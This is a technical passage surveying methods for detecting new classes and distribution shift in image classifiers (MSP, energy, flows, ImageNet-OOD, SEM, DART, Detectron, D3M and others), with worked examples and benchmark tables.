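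The training labels may not determine whether an image shows new content either. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that is trained to tell dogs from vehicles and then shown a cat. Its training images fit the rules "dog or vehicle" and "animal or vehicle" equally well. The cat belongs to a new class under the first rule, but under the second it is an animal with a new appearance, and grouping it with the dogs is correct. The rule a network learns depends on the features it relies on, so two networks with perfect accuracy on dogs and vehicles could have learned different rules.

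### Scores for single images

Most methods for finding new classes test one image at a time. They compute an OOD score, usually from an already trained classifier, and flag the image if the score passes a threshold.

A classifier's last layer produces a number f_k(x) for each class k, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A low value suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The energy score uses the same logits without turning them into probabilities:

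E(x) = −ln Σ_k exp(f_k)

Here a high value suggests that the image is unfamiliar. MSP depends only on the differences between logits, while energy also depends on their overall size.

Suppose the dog-and-vehicle classifier outputs logits of 10 for dog and 2 for vehicle on a sharp photograph of a dog. Blurring the photograph halves the strength of every feature, so the logits drop to 5 and 1. A sharp photograph of a cat, which has many doglike features, gets 6 and 0.

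| Image | Logits | MSP | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp dog | 10 and 2 | 0.9997 | −10.0 |
| Blurred dog | 5 and 1 | 0.982 | −5.0 |
| Sharp cat | 6 and 0 | 0.998 | −6.0 |

The cat scores as more familiar than the blurred dog on both maximum softmax probability (MSP) and energy. A blurred image and an unfamiliar animal can both produce small logits, so neither score can distinguish between the two causes. Blur also changes the energy far more than it changes the MSP, because it shrinks all the logits together.

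The Mahalanobis distance uses the features in the layer before the logits. Write a for an image's features, μ_c for the average features of training images in class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how features vary within classes. The score is the distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min over c of (a − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ scales each change relative to the usual spread in that direction. A change of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score if the feature has a standard deviation of 1, but 25 if the standard deviation is 0.1. When all the training photographs were well exposed, features that respond to exposure vary little, so a slightly dark picture of a dog can be far from every class.

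Most newer scores modify these. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) compares several. ViM combines the energy with a penalty for any part of the features that lies outside the training set's main directions of variation. ReAct caps unusually strong features before the network computes its logits.

Another approach is to train a generative model to estimate p(x) itself and flag images with a low likelihood. A normalising flow, for example, is an invertible network g that turns an image into a list of numbers z = g(x), which for training images should look like independent draws from a bell curve. The likelihood of an image is then

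ln p(x) = ln p_Z(g(x)) + ln |det ∂g/∂x|

where p_Z is the density of the bell curves and the second term corrects for how much the network stretches or squeezes the space around the image.

Flows often assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) found that likelihoods were very sensitive to added noise but were high for blurred or recoloured images. Flows mainly learn how neighbouring pixels relate, so they assign high likelihoods to smooth images, where each pixel is easy to predict from the next.

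An image can be more probable than anything in the training set. Suppose z has 1,000 numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1. If we ignore the correction term and a constant, the log-likelihood is −½Σz², which is about −500 for ordinary images, give or take 22. If blur halves all the numbers, the log-likelihood rises to about −125. No training image came near that value, so it is better evidence of a change than of normality. Detectors based on "typicality" therefore flag values either above or below the usual range.

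### What the detectors react to

A benchmark for new-class detection usually takes its new classes from a different collection than the known ones. The images then differ in source as well as in content, and a detector can do well by reacting to the source. Yang and colleagues built a set of new classes that look as much as possible like ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes come from a larger collection of about 21,000. They chose the new classes from the same larger collection and removed several kinds of ambiguous case:

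- classes that contain a known class or belong to one, such as "frozen dessert", which overlaps with "ice cream";
- all living things, because the collection's hierarchy is inconsistent about them (it does not link "cattle" to "herbivore");
- classes like the cat, which a network might count as a new look of a broader category it has learned;
- classes that people cannot tell from a known one by eye, such as violas and violins.

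The last step took 20 hours of manual selection, followed by a 6-hour review of the images. The result, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images of 637 classes.

The researchers tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives the average AUC for six of the detectors. The first two columns of figures show how well they separated new classes from ordinary ImageNet photographs. The last column shows how well they separated ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-R, which consists of artistic renditions of known classes.

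| Detector | New classes from another source | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against artistic renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.846 | 0.798 | 0.480 |
| Largest logit | 0.879 | 0.805 | 0.404 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.799 | 0.389 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.760 | 0.648 | 0.378 |
| ViM | 0.889 | 0.798 | 0.359 |
| ReAct | 0.827 | 0.634 | 0.350 |

When the new classes came from another source, ViM beat MSP by 0.043. On ImageNet-OOD it had no advantage, and the best of the nine detectors beat MSP by only 0.009. ASH-B, which keeps only the strongest features, went from beating MSP by 0.055 to doing slightly worse than it. Much of the apparent progress since MSP therefore came from detectors reacting to the source of the images.

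An AUC below 0.5 in the last column means that the detector usually scored an artistic rendition of a known class as more unusual than a photograph of a new class. All nine detectors did this, MSP least often.

Artistic renditions might be easier to detect simply because they are further from ImageNet than the new classes are, so the researchers used a self-supervised encoder to measure each image's distance from its nearest ImageNet picture and compared groups at similar distances. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the artistic renditions more easily than the new classes. This matching may be imperfect, since self-supervised encoders tend to discard differences in colour and sharpness and may understate how different a drawing looks.

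Two further experiments do not depend on the matching. One is only an illustration, since it used a single photograph of an ostrich, a known class. The classifier was almost 100% confident, and MSP and three newer detectors (energy, ViM and ReAct) each scored the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. When the researchers zoomed in on the ostrich, confidence fell only to 98%, and MSP still scored the picture as more familiar than 95.3% of those images. The figure fell to 83.7% for energy, 61.6% for ViM and 61.4% for ReAct, although the bird and the classifier's answer had not changed.

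The other experiment used five networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so no image should be more familiar to it than any other, and a reliable detector should have an AUC of about 0.5. The detectors did on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged blurred photographs as unfamiliar and rated noisy ones as more familiar than clean ones. Some of the response to image quality therefore comes from how pixels pass through a network, regardless of what the network has learned.

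Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different set of new ImageNet classes. Replacing MSP with energy raised the AUC for detecting artistic renditions from 0.805 to 0.870, and for corrupted photographs from 0.646 to 0.681. For new classes, the AUC stayed at 0.750 on the harder half and fell from 0.802 to 0.798 on the easier half.

Because ImageNet-OOD excludes living things, it does not test whether detectors flag unknown animals, as they should. It also leaves out the most easily confused classes, so its results probably overstate how well detectors perform.

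### Disagreement over what to flag

Whether a detector should react to a zoomed ostrich depends on the detector's purpose, and researchers disagree about that. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (a different Yang from the one behind ImageNet-OOD), argue that a detector should flag only new classes and tolerate changed appearance. They reason that the main goal of machine learning is to generalise beyond the training distribution, and that a benchmark contradicts that goal if it rewards a detector for rejecting blurred dogs. They call their alternative "full-spectrum detection" because it counts changed images of known classes as familiar. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, add that a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't mark an altered dog as unknown. If a system declines to answer whenever its detector flags an image, a detector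 that reacts to changed appearance also cancels any robustness the classifier has to those changes.

Supporters of failure detection want to flag every image the classifier gets wrong, whatever the cause. They would accept a blurred photo of a dog that the classifier recognises, but flag one that it labels as a sheep. Images of new classes always count as failures.

Under this aim, MSP beat all eight newer detectors in every comparison the ImageNet-OOD researchers ran. On a mix of ordinary ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-OOD, MSP's AUC was 0.869, compared with 0.841 for the largest logit, which had been slightly better at finding new classes. The researchers traced the reversal to ImageNet photographs that the classifier had misclassified. The largest logit ranked new classes almost exactly as MSP did, but it scored these misclassified photographs as more familiar. This is a disadvantage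 when the task is to catch errors, although it helps when the task is to accept all known classes.

Each aim has a drawback. In the full-spectrum benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, a standard network's accuracy on known classes fell from 76% to 54% once the test included images with changed appearance. A perfect full-spectrum detector would accept all the known-class images in this test, and the network would misclassify nearly half of them. Failure detection avoids this problem but defines "unfamiliar" relative to one model. Viviers and colleagues object that the grounds for rejecting an image then differ between models, even within the same dataset. Failure detection also can't help someone who has no classifier and wants to know whether a camera is failing.

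Wang and colleagues prefer to measure the two kinds of shift on separate axes. They imagine a car whose vision system was trained to recognise other cars in daylight. The first bicycle it encounters should trigger a warning that the object is unknown, while driving at night should trigger a different warning, that the objects are familiar but the system's accuracy has probably dropped.

They also propose outlier-aware accuracy, which measures how well a system classifies changed images and flags those it would misclassify. A passed image counts as correct if the classifier labels it correctly, and a flagged image counts as correct if the classifier would have been wrong. Suppose the system sees 1,000 night photographs and the classifier is right on 700. Passing everything scores 0.70, flagging everything scores 0.30, and flagging exactly the 300 errors scores 1. Averaged over many thresholds,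 MSP scored 0.661 in their trials and energy 0.655, so the choice between the two made little difference.

The aims suit different users. Someone collecting examples of new species needs new-class detection, a hospital that wants to catch wrong diagnoses needs failure detection, and an engineer who maintains cameras needs to detect only changes in appearance.

### Subtracting the style

Several methods try to separate content from appearance, and each rests on an assumption about where in the image or the network the two can be found. For full-spectrum detection, Yang and colleagues proposed a score called SEM. They assume that an image's features x consist of a content part x_s and a style part x_n that vary independently, so that p(x) = p(x_s) p(x_n). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the score:

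SEM(x) = ln p(x_s) = ln p(x) − ln p(x_n)

The method estimates p(x) from the network's last features, which reflect both content and style. It estimates p(x_n) from the average and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer, which mostly reflect properties such as contrast and texture. If blur lowers both ln p(x) and ln p(x_n) by 10, the changes cancel and the score stays the same. An unknown animal in an ordinary photograph should lower only ln p(x), and so lower the score.

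The researchers first showed how much earlier methods relied on style. They trained a network on MNIST digits and used letters and small clothing pictures as new content. Energy reached an AUC of 0.995, and a score based on style alone, with no information about shapes, reached 0.998. When they added digits from house numbers and postal envelopes to the images that should count as familiar, the AUC for energy fell to 0.316, while SEM reached 0.885.

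SEM's advantage was smaller on photographs, with an AUC of 0.757 against 0.725 for the best other method. On COVID-19 chest X-rays, where images from other hospitals counted as familiar, SEM scored 0.972 and the best other method 0.800. The new content in that test was CT scans and bone X-rays, which are easier to tell from the familiar images than chest X-rays showing an unfamiliar lung disease would be.

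Most of the gain over energy on letters and clothing came from how the method models the last features, since the AUC was still 0.873 without subtracting the style. The subtraction helped more with new content that looked nothing like digits, such as photographs of scenes and textures, where it raised the AUC from 0.608 to 0.697.

Wang and colleagues later tested SEM on three benchmarks whose known and new classes come from similar collections and so differ little in style. SEM's average AUC was 0.42, worse than guessing, while MSP averaged 0.92. This is probably because content and style are not independent. Pictures of ships, for example, tend to contain blue water, which affects the first layer. Subtracting ln p(x_n) also raises the score of any image with unusual colours, so a new class with unusual colours can appear familiar.

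### Splitting fine detail from coarse

Viviers and colleagues distinguish semantic shift from covariate shift by splitting each image into low and high frequencies. They blur the image slightly to get the low frequencies x_L, which show broad shapes, and subtract the result from the original to get the high frequencies x_H, which contain edges, grain and noise. They define semantic shift as a change in the distribution of x_L that leaves p(x_H|x_L), the distribution of fine detail given a coarse image, about the same. They define covariate shift as a change in p(x_H|x_L) while the distribution of x_L stays the same.

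Their detector, CovariateFlow, is a normalising flow that learns p(x_H|x_L). To score an image, it measures how far the log-likelihood and its steepness each lie from their training averages, in standard deviations, and adds the two distances. As in the calculation with 1,000 numbers, values above or below the average both raise the score.

They tested it on photographs with many kinds of corruption at five strengths. The average AUC was 0.749 on CIFAR-10 and 0.723 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, higher than for any other generative model they tried. On CIFAR-10, the average rose from 0.66 for the weakest corruptions to 0.82 for the strongest. Likelihood alone would have been misleading. Its AUC on the ImageNet subset was 0.255, which means the model assigned a higher likelihood to a corrupted picture than to a clean one about three times in four.

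These trials show that the detector detects corruption, but they don't show that it does not respond to new content, because every corrupted picture showed a known class. The definition is also doubtful for many ordinary shifts. Nightfall darkens the broad shapes in a scene, so it changes x_L and would not count as pure covariate shift. A new fabric or kind of tissue may differ from known ones mainly in its fine texture, so it could be mistaken for covariate shift. The split suits sensor faults such as noise and loss of focus, which the researchers designed it to handle.

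### Using more than one number

Several scores might distinguish a blurred dog from a cat even if a single score cannot. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that any single score misses some shifts. If more than one image has a particular score, some of those images can become more common and others rarer without changing how often that score occurs. Doing this in two different ways produces two different shifts with the same distribution of scores, so no test on the score can distinguish them from each other or from the original data.

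The researchers' method, DISC, uses many numbers instead. This narrows the blind spot but does not remove it, because any representation that discards information has one. The numbers come from a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. DISC adds noise to an image at several strengths, has the model clean it each time, and compares the noisy and cleaned versions. Some comparisons measure pixel errors, and others measure structure, texture or similarity as a person would see it. The researchers hope that different shifts leave different patterns across noise strengths and measures.

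They tested whether the patterns reveal the type of shift. ImageNet was the familiar set, and the unfamiliar images came from five sources, including corrupted photographs, new classes and handwritten digits. The table shows how often each method assigned an image to the right source, either by grouping similar images without labels or by training a small network on labelled examples of every shift.

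| Method | ImageNet, no labels | ImageNet, labelled shifts | CIFAR-10, no labels | CIFAR-10, labelled shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 23% | 23% | 42% | 43% |
| Ten earlier scores together | 23% | 34% | 49% | 71% |
| DISC | 48% | 62% | 51% | 71% |

On ImageNet, the energy score did little better than guessing, and DISC did far better than even ten scores combined. On CIFAR-10, the ten scores together did about as well as DISC, which suggests that much of DISC's benefit there came from using more numbers rather than from the diffusion model.

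The higher figures depend on labelled examples of the same shifts that appear in the test, which an operator rarely has. The labels supply the missing assumption about which differences matter, but only for shifts that somebody has foreseen. Another limitation is that the task was to name the source of an image, and handwritten digits differ from photographs in both content and appearance. DISC also takes more computation than an ordinary score because it must remove noise from every image at many noise strengths.

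### Following both groups as conditions change

A camera in fog sees known and unknown objects through the same fog. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, build on this assumption. They observed that corruption moves the features of known and new classes, but that a straight line in feature space still separates the two groups well. Their method, DART, follows that line as conditions change, without labels or retraining:

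1. Split the first batch in two by MSP and average the features of each group. The averages serve as prototypes of "known" and "new".
2. Score each image in the next batch by its distances d_known and d_new to the two prototypes: score = 1 − d_known/(d_known + d_new). An image three times as far from "known" as from "new" scores 0.25.
3. Split the batch again by this score, leave out extreme images, and move each prototype towards the average of its group.
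4. Repeat for every batch. Average the scores from several layers, because noise and blur damage different layers, and check now and then whether the prototypes have swapped places.

The trials applied 15 corruptions at their greatest strength to both known and new classes. With ImageNet as the known set, detectors that rely on statistics from training dropped to an AUC of about 0.5. DART's AUC exceeded that of every earlier method tested by at least 0.09 on corrupted images and at least 0.05 on clean ones. When the new content was textures, the gain under corruption reached 0.15.

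In the main trials, half of every batch showed new content, all from one collection, which is close to ideal for a method that looks for two groups. In a real stream, new classes may make up one image in a thousand or none at all, and a rule that always splits the batch in two would still put some images in the "new" group. The assumption of shared conditions can also fail. If fog reaches only one of two cameras, the prototypes could end up representing foggy and clear images instead of new and known classes.

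### Results on full-spectrum benchmarks

OpenOOD, a shared test platform for these detectors, has the most systematic comparison of how well they tolerate changed appearance. Zhang and colleagues used it to evaluate about 40 methods. In the full-spectrum version for ImageNet, corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and the ImageNetV2 remake count as familiar, and detectors should flag only new classes.

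For new classes that are hard to tell from known ones, the AUC of most detectors fell by more than 0.10 compared with the standard version. MSP fell from 0.760 to 0.608. MOS, which trains the classifier with a two-level hierarchy of classes, had the smallest drop, from 0.729 to 0.662. The highest AUC was 0.697, from the SHE detector on a network trained with AugMix, which uses distorted and blended copies of the training images.

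AugMix raised SHE's AUC from 0.612, a larger gain than switching detectors usually gave. Such training teaches the network that distortion does not affect the label, an assumption that unlabelled images cannot supply. Large self-supervised encoders may also help. In every comparison, a simple classifier on features from one of them, DINOv2, outperformed a network of the same design trained on ImageNet labels at detection.

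Newer methods may have passed the 2023 record of 0.697, but many recent results are hard to compare with it. Guglielmo and Masana, for example, report their main results on the standard version, which doesn't penalize detectors for reacting to changed appearance. Their trials also show that a detector's performance can depend heavily on the network. ASH-S, which strengthens the strongest features and discards the rest, had an average AUC of 0.897 on the older ResNet-50 but 0.269 on the newer ConvNeXt-B. Guglielmo and Masana's own method ranks an image's features by strength, then replaces the strengths with a standard set of values in the same order. It scored lower than ASH-S on ResNet-50, but its AUC stayed between 0.81 and 0.87 on all five networks trained on ImageNet.

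## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

A large change in the images doesn't always reduce a classifier's accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues showed this with COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects taken from all sides. Their reference images showed the objects at angles from 0° to 175°, and their new images showed them at angles from 180° to 355°. The two-sample tests detected a clear shift, but none when the researchers mixed the angles at random before splitting the collection. The classifier lost no accuracy on the unfamiliar angles, perhaps because many objects look much the same from the front and the back.

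An operator who withdrew this classifier after the alarm would have lost a working system. A shift is harmful only if it lowers accuracy by more than the operator can tolerate, and comparing images does not measure accuracy.

### Why unlabelled images do not determine accuracy

Suppose a hospital installs a new scanner, and 200 of its next 1,000 chest X-rays show a faint haze that no earlier X-ray had. The classifier labels all 200 as healthy and is right about the other 800. Its accuracy on the 1,000 X-rays is 100% if the haze is a scanner fault and the 200 patients are healthy, but 80% if the haze is a sign of pneumonia that the old scanner could not record.

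The images and the classifier's outputs are identical in both worlds. Any method that uses only these must give the same accuracy estimate in both, so it will be wrong by at least 10 percentage points in at least one of them. If every new X-ray were hazy, accuracy would be 100% in one world and 0% in the other, and the estimate would be wrong by at least 50 points in at least one. Rabanser and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions about a shift, the damage it does can be arbitrarily severe.

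*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) examines which assumptions would allow learning to succeed with labelled training data and unlabelled new data. One is that the two input distributions are close. Another is that some single classifier, of the kind in use, has low error in both settings. An operator can check the first assumption with a two-sample test, but cannot check any classifier's error in the new setting without labels from that setting.

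### How far the covariate shift assumption helps

Under covariate shift, p(y|x) stays the same, so what the operator learned about how images relate to labels before the shift still applies. If the labelled reference set already contained hazy X-rays, the operator can use their labels to judge the new ones. For example, if nearly all the hazy X-rays in the reference set came from healthy patients, nearly all the new ones do too.

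The operator can then estimate accuracy by reweighting. Write a(x) for the probability that the classifier is right about image x. This depends only on the classifier and on p(y|x), neither of which has changed. With r(x) for the density ratio p_test(x)/p_ref(x),

new accuracy = Σ p_test(x) a(x) = Σ p_ref(x) r(x) a(x)

The last sum is an average over reference images, which have labels. In the weather example, where the share of cloudy images rose from 5% to 60%, each cloudy reference image gets a weight of 0.60/0.05 = 12 and each sunny one a weight of 0.40/0.95 = 0.42. The estimate is

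0.95 × 0.42 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 12 × 0.70 = 0.81

which is the correct answer. But it rests mostly on the few cloudy images in the reference set. If there are 50 of them among 1,000, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, even if the operator knows the density ratio exactly.

If the reference set has no cloudy images, the density ratio for them is infinite and there is nothing to reweight. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, state the problem in terms of a distribution's support, roughly the region where it has positive probability. Outside the training distribution's support, p(y|x) is undefined, so any value is consistent with the training data. The hazy X-rays fall outside it, so both worlds satisfy the definition of covariate shift, because there were no earlier hazy X-rays whose labels could contradict either one.

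Chen and Xia avoid this problem by pairing each new input with nearby old inputs and comparing their labels. They then bound the error, assuming that the model's outputs and the loss do not change abruptly between neighbours. However, comparing labels requires labelled data from both settings, so their method does not help an operator who has no labels from the new setting.

In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner prove that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the number of samples needed to learn grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. For images, that set is enormous. The paper also shows that in some settings most of these samples can be unlabelled ones from the new distribution, which are much easier to obtain.

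### Labelling the images that look newest

The simplest way to tell whether a shift is harmful is to label a few test images. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having an expert label the images that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the test set. The operator then measures the deployed classifier's accuracy on these images and treats the shift as harmful if that accuracy is below a chosen threshold.

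In the researchers' trials, this method gave a good approximation of the true accuracy with one label for every 100 to 1,000 images, or 10 to 100 labels for a batch of 10,000. It correctly flagged a shift created by rotating, moving and zooming handwritten digits.

The selected images are not a representative sample, because the domain classifier chose them for being unusual. In the weather example, the 50 images that the classifier most confidently labels as new will probably all be cloudy, so the operator will measure an accuracy of about 70% on them, although accuracy on the whole batch is 81%.

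The operator can also mistake a harmful shift for a harmless one. Suppose new software prints a bright date in the corner of half the images, which does no harm, while a slightly loose lens blurs the other half and causes mistakes. The domain classifier will be most confident about the dated images, so the operator will label those, find that the deployed classifier handles them well, and conclude that the shift is harmless.

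Labelling 50 randomly chosen images takes the same effort and gives an unbiased estimate of overall accuracy, with a margin of about 11 points either way in the weather example. But a random sample is worse at finding a rare problem. If fog appears in 20 of 1,000 images and the classifier gets only 30% of those right, a random sample of 50 will contain one foggy image on average, while the top 50 could contain all 20. An operator who can label 100 images could do both, using 50 random images to estimate accuracy and the top 50 to look for problems.

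### Detectron: training models to disagree

Detectron, the test by Ginsberg and colleagues, needs no labels for the new images. It relies on the idea that if several models fit the training data equally well but disagree about the new images, the training data do not determine the right answers for those images. If all such models agree, the training extends to the new images.

A model can be accurate on images that its training set doesn't cover. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a small network on digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees. It was almost equally accurate at every angle they tried between −5 and 85 degrees, so a shift from 40 to 50 degrees should not cause an alarm. But a domain classifier could learn to detect that rotation, and a test based on it would then report a shift.

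Random retraining seldom reveals how far models could disagree, so Detectron trains them to do it. Let f be the deployed classifier, P the labelled training set, Q the set of new images, and N the number of classes. A second model g learns by minimising

L = [Σ over P of ℓ(g(x), y) + λ Σ over Q of ℓ̃(g(x), f(x))] / (|P| + |Q|)

Here |P| and |Q| are the numbers of images in the two sets. The first loss, ℓ, is the ordinary cross-entropy, −ln of the probability that g assigns to the correct label. It keeps g accurate on the training data. The disagreement loss is

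ℓ̃ = −1/(N − 1) × Σ over c ≠ f(x) of ln g_c(x)

where g_c(x) is the probability that g assigns to class c. The sum leaves out the class that f predicted, so g lowers this loss by moving probability away from that class and spreading it evenly over the others. Suppose there are three classes and f predicts "cat". If g assigns 80% to cat and 10% to each of the other two, the loss is 2.30. If it assigns nothing to cat and 50% to each of the others, the loss is 0.69, the lowest possible. The more obvious approach of maximising the ordinary loss for "cat" has no such limit, which makes training unstable.

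The weight λ is 1/(|Q| + 1). With 50 new images it is 1/51, so disagreeing on all 50 earns a total reward of 50/51, slightly less than the reward of 1 for getting one more training image right. Agreement on the training data therefore takes priority, and g disagrees only where this costs it nothing. (The argument counts right and wrong answers, so it is only approximate for the smooth loss that the network actually minimises.)

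The whole test runs as follows:

1. Copy f and train the copy with the loss above. Stop early if its accuracy on held-out reference images falls by more than five percentage points.
2. Remove the new images on which the copy now disagrees with f, and train another copy on those that remain. Repeat until there are up to five copies.
3. Compute the disagreement rate, the share of the new images on which any copy disagreed with f.
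4. Do the same with an equally large batch of fresh reference images, and repeat this 100 times with different batches.
5. Raise an alarm if the disagreement rate on the new images is higher than on 95% of the reference batches.

The reference batches are necessary because a large network can learn to disagree on almost anything. With enough training, the disagreement rate reaches 100% on both familiar and unfamiliar images, and the test becomes useless. Disagreement rises faster on unfamiliar images, however, so Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping training when the rate on reference images is about 50%.

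Detectron computes its statistic on the same images it trained on. This would normally invalidate a test, but it is acceptable here because every reference batch goes through the same training. By reusing the images, Detectron doesn't have to set aside any of the new ones, which matters when there are only 10.

A variant uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes. For each image, it averages the predictions of f and the copies and computes the entropy of the average. It then uses a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare the entropies of the new images with those of the reference images.

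### How well Detectron works

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on two image shifts. The first was from CIFAR-10 to its remake, CIFAR-10.1, where their classifier's accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. The second used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph-node tissue. They trained a classifier to find cancer in images from three hospitals, and its accuracy fell from 93% to 81% on images from another hospital with different equipment. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate, each based on 100 batches.

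| Method | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Camelyon17, 10 images | Camelyon17, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs (BBSD) | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% |
| Deep kernel MMD | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% |
| Ensemble, disagreement | 23% | 74% | 10% | 13% |
| Ensemble, entropy | 33% | 68% | 14% | 82% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% |

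The ensembles consist of five networks that learned the same task from different random starting points and were not trained to disagree. They are the fairest comparison because they isolate the effect of training for disagreement. With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, Detectron's entropy variant detected the shift in 92% of batches and the better ensemble in 74%, a difference too large to be chance. With 10 images, the gap between 37% and 33% could easily be chance. On Camelyon17, Detectron detected the shift in 97% of batches of 10 images, compared with 42% for the best other method.

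An estimate of accuracy can also serve as a shift test if the operator checks how much it varies between reference batches. Ginsberg and colleagues tried this with the projection norm, which detected the shift to CIFAR-10.1 in 39% of batches of 50 images and needed batches of about 500 to come close to 100%. They left out a simpler estimator by Garg and colleagues (2022) because, as a shift test, it amounts to BBSD.

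Detectron's high detection rates do not show that it measures harm. Suppose an operator had labels for all 50 images in a batch from CIFAR-10.1 and counted the classifier's errors. At a 5% significance level, the operator would need at least 12 errors to conclude that accuracy had fallen below 87%. With a true accuracy of 77%, this would happen in about 49% of batches. The same test on batches of 10 images from Camelyon17 would detect a drop in accuracy about 29% of the time. Detectron detects these shifts much more often than counting errors would, so it must be responding to more than the errors in the batch.

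Some evidence suggests that disagreement and errors are related. On CIFAR-10.1, the deployed classifier was more accurate on the images that all the copies still agreed about, and this accuracy rose as the number of copies grew. The classifier was therefore more likely to be wrong about images that the copies disagreed about early. But every shift in the trials was harmful, including a third one in tables of heart patients' data, so a detector that raised an alarm at any difference would have scored 100%.

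Detectron counts a shift as harmful if there are models that do well on the old data but disagree more often about the new data. Hazy X-rays would meet this definition whether or not the haze reduced accuracy, because models can't learn what haze means from the training data. An alarm from Detectron is therefore best read as a warning that the classifier is guessing, though its guesses may be right.

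### Detectron's costs and its blind spot

The main drawback is the amount of training. With 100 reference batches and up to five copies for each, an operator may have to train 500 networks to set the threshold, and has to repeat this for any other batch size. This can all be done before deployment, and training is short because each copy starts from the finished classifier. In one experiment with 100 images from CIFAR-10.1, each copy trained for a single step, and ten steps in total were enough to distinguish shifted from unshifted batches almost perfectly. Each check of new images still requires training up to five more copies and access to the original training data, which a hospital may not be allowed to keep.

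Detectron can miss a harmful shift if the model is too simple for the task. Suppose the correct label is "yes" when some measurement lies between 2 and 5 and "no" otherwise, and all the training examples lie between 0 and 4. A model that can only learn a single threshold will place it at 2 and label every training example correctly. If new examples have values between 6 and 7, the model will wrongly label them all "yes". Every other threshold that fits the training data also labels them "yes", so no copy can disagree with the model, and Detectron does not detect the shift.

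Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate this with straight lines fitted to classes that a curve separates. They call the limitation unavoidable, but add that such a model will often do poorly on familiar data too, so few people would deploy it. The threshold model shows that such a model can still do well on familiar data. They are also less concerned about deep networks, which can represent very complicated rules. If a model is too flexible, however, many different rules fit the training data and start to disagree close to it, so the test raises alarms at small shifts that may do no damage.

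### D3M: monitoring without the training data

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, replace the repeated training with random draws. Their method, D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring), builds the possible disagreement into the classifier from the start:

1. Train the classifier with a last layer that outputs a mean and a spread for each logit, instead of a single number. Its ordinary prediction averages over this spread.
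2. Take a batch of held-out reference images and draw a random set of logits for each image, which gives an alternative set of labels. Do this many times. Record the highest share of images on which any one set of labels differs from the ordinary predictions.
3. Repeat this for many reference batches to learn how high the maximum normally goes.
4. Apply the same procedure to each new batch, and raise an alarm if its maximum exceeds a high percentile of the reference values.

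Suppose a batch has 20 images and the most deviant set of labels differs from the ordinary predictions on 7 of them, so the maximum disagreement is 35%. If the maximum was below 25% in 95% of reference batches, the monitor raises an alarm.

Once the threshold is set, D3M needs only the classifier and the new images, so it could run on a small device or in a hospital that has deleted its training data. But the classifier must have the special last layer. The random draws come only from that layer and tend to agree. The researchers raise a "temperature" setting to make the draws more varied, but setting it too high can cause constant false alarms.

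D3M detected the shift to CIFAR-10.1 in 40% of batches of 10 and 74% of batches of 50. For Camelyon17, the rates were 89% and 99%. These rates are close to those of Detectron's disagreement variant, although D3M's results varied much more between runs. The comparison may favor D3M because the paper states a significance level of 10% for its experiments, but its figures for the other methods are identical to those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%. The paper also omits Detectron's stronger entropy variant.

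Unlike the Detectron trials, the D3M trials included a shift that did little damage. The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then tested it on each later half-year. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, fewer than the comparison methods did. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups that included other ages, its performance dropped clearly and D3M detected the change. Both results come from tables of clinical data, and the paper includes no harmless shift in images.

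### Testing detectors on harmless shifts

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, made the broader comparison that was missing, covering seven harmful shifts and seven harmless ones. They studied prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which are models for tabular data that take the labelled training examples as part of their input and make predictions without further training. To include images, they converted each one into an embedding and used the embedding's numbers as table columns.

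CALD, a detector related to Detectron, briefly trains the last part of the model to change its original predictions on the new batch while staying accurate on a small labelled set of familiar examples, the anchor set. These two aims conflict when the batch is familiar, so the error on the anchor set stays high. If the batch is unfamiliar, the model's predictions on it can change without affecting those on the anchor set, and the anchor error falls. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the anchor error is unusually low.

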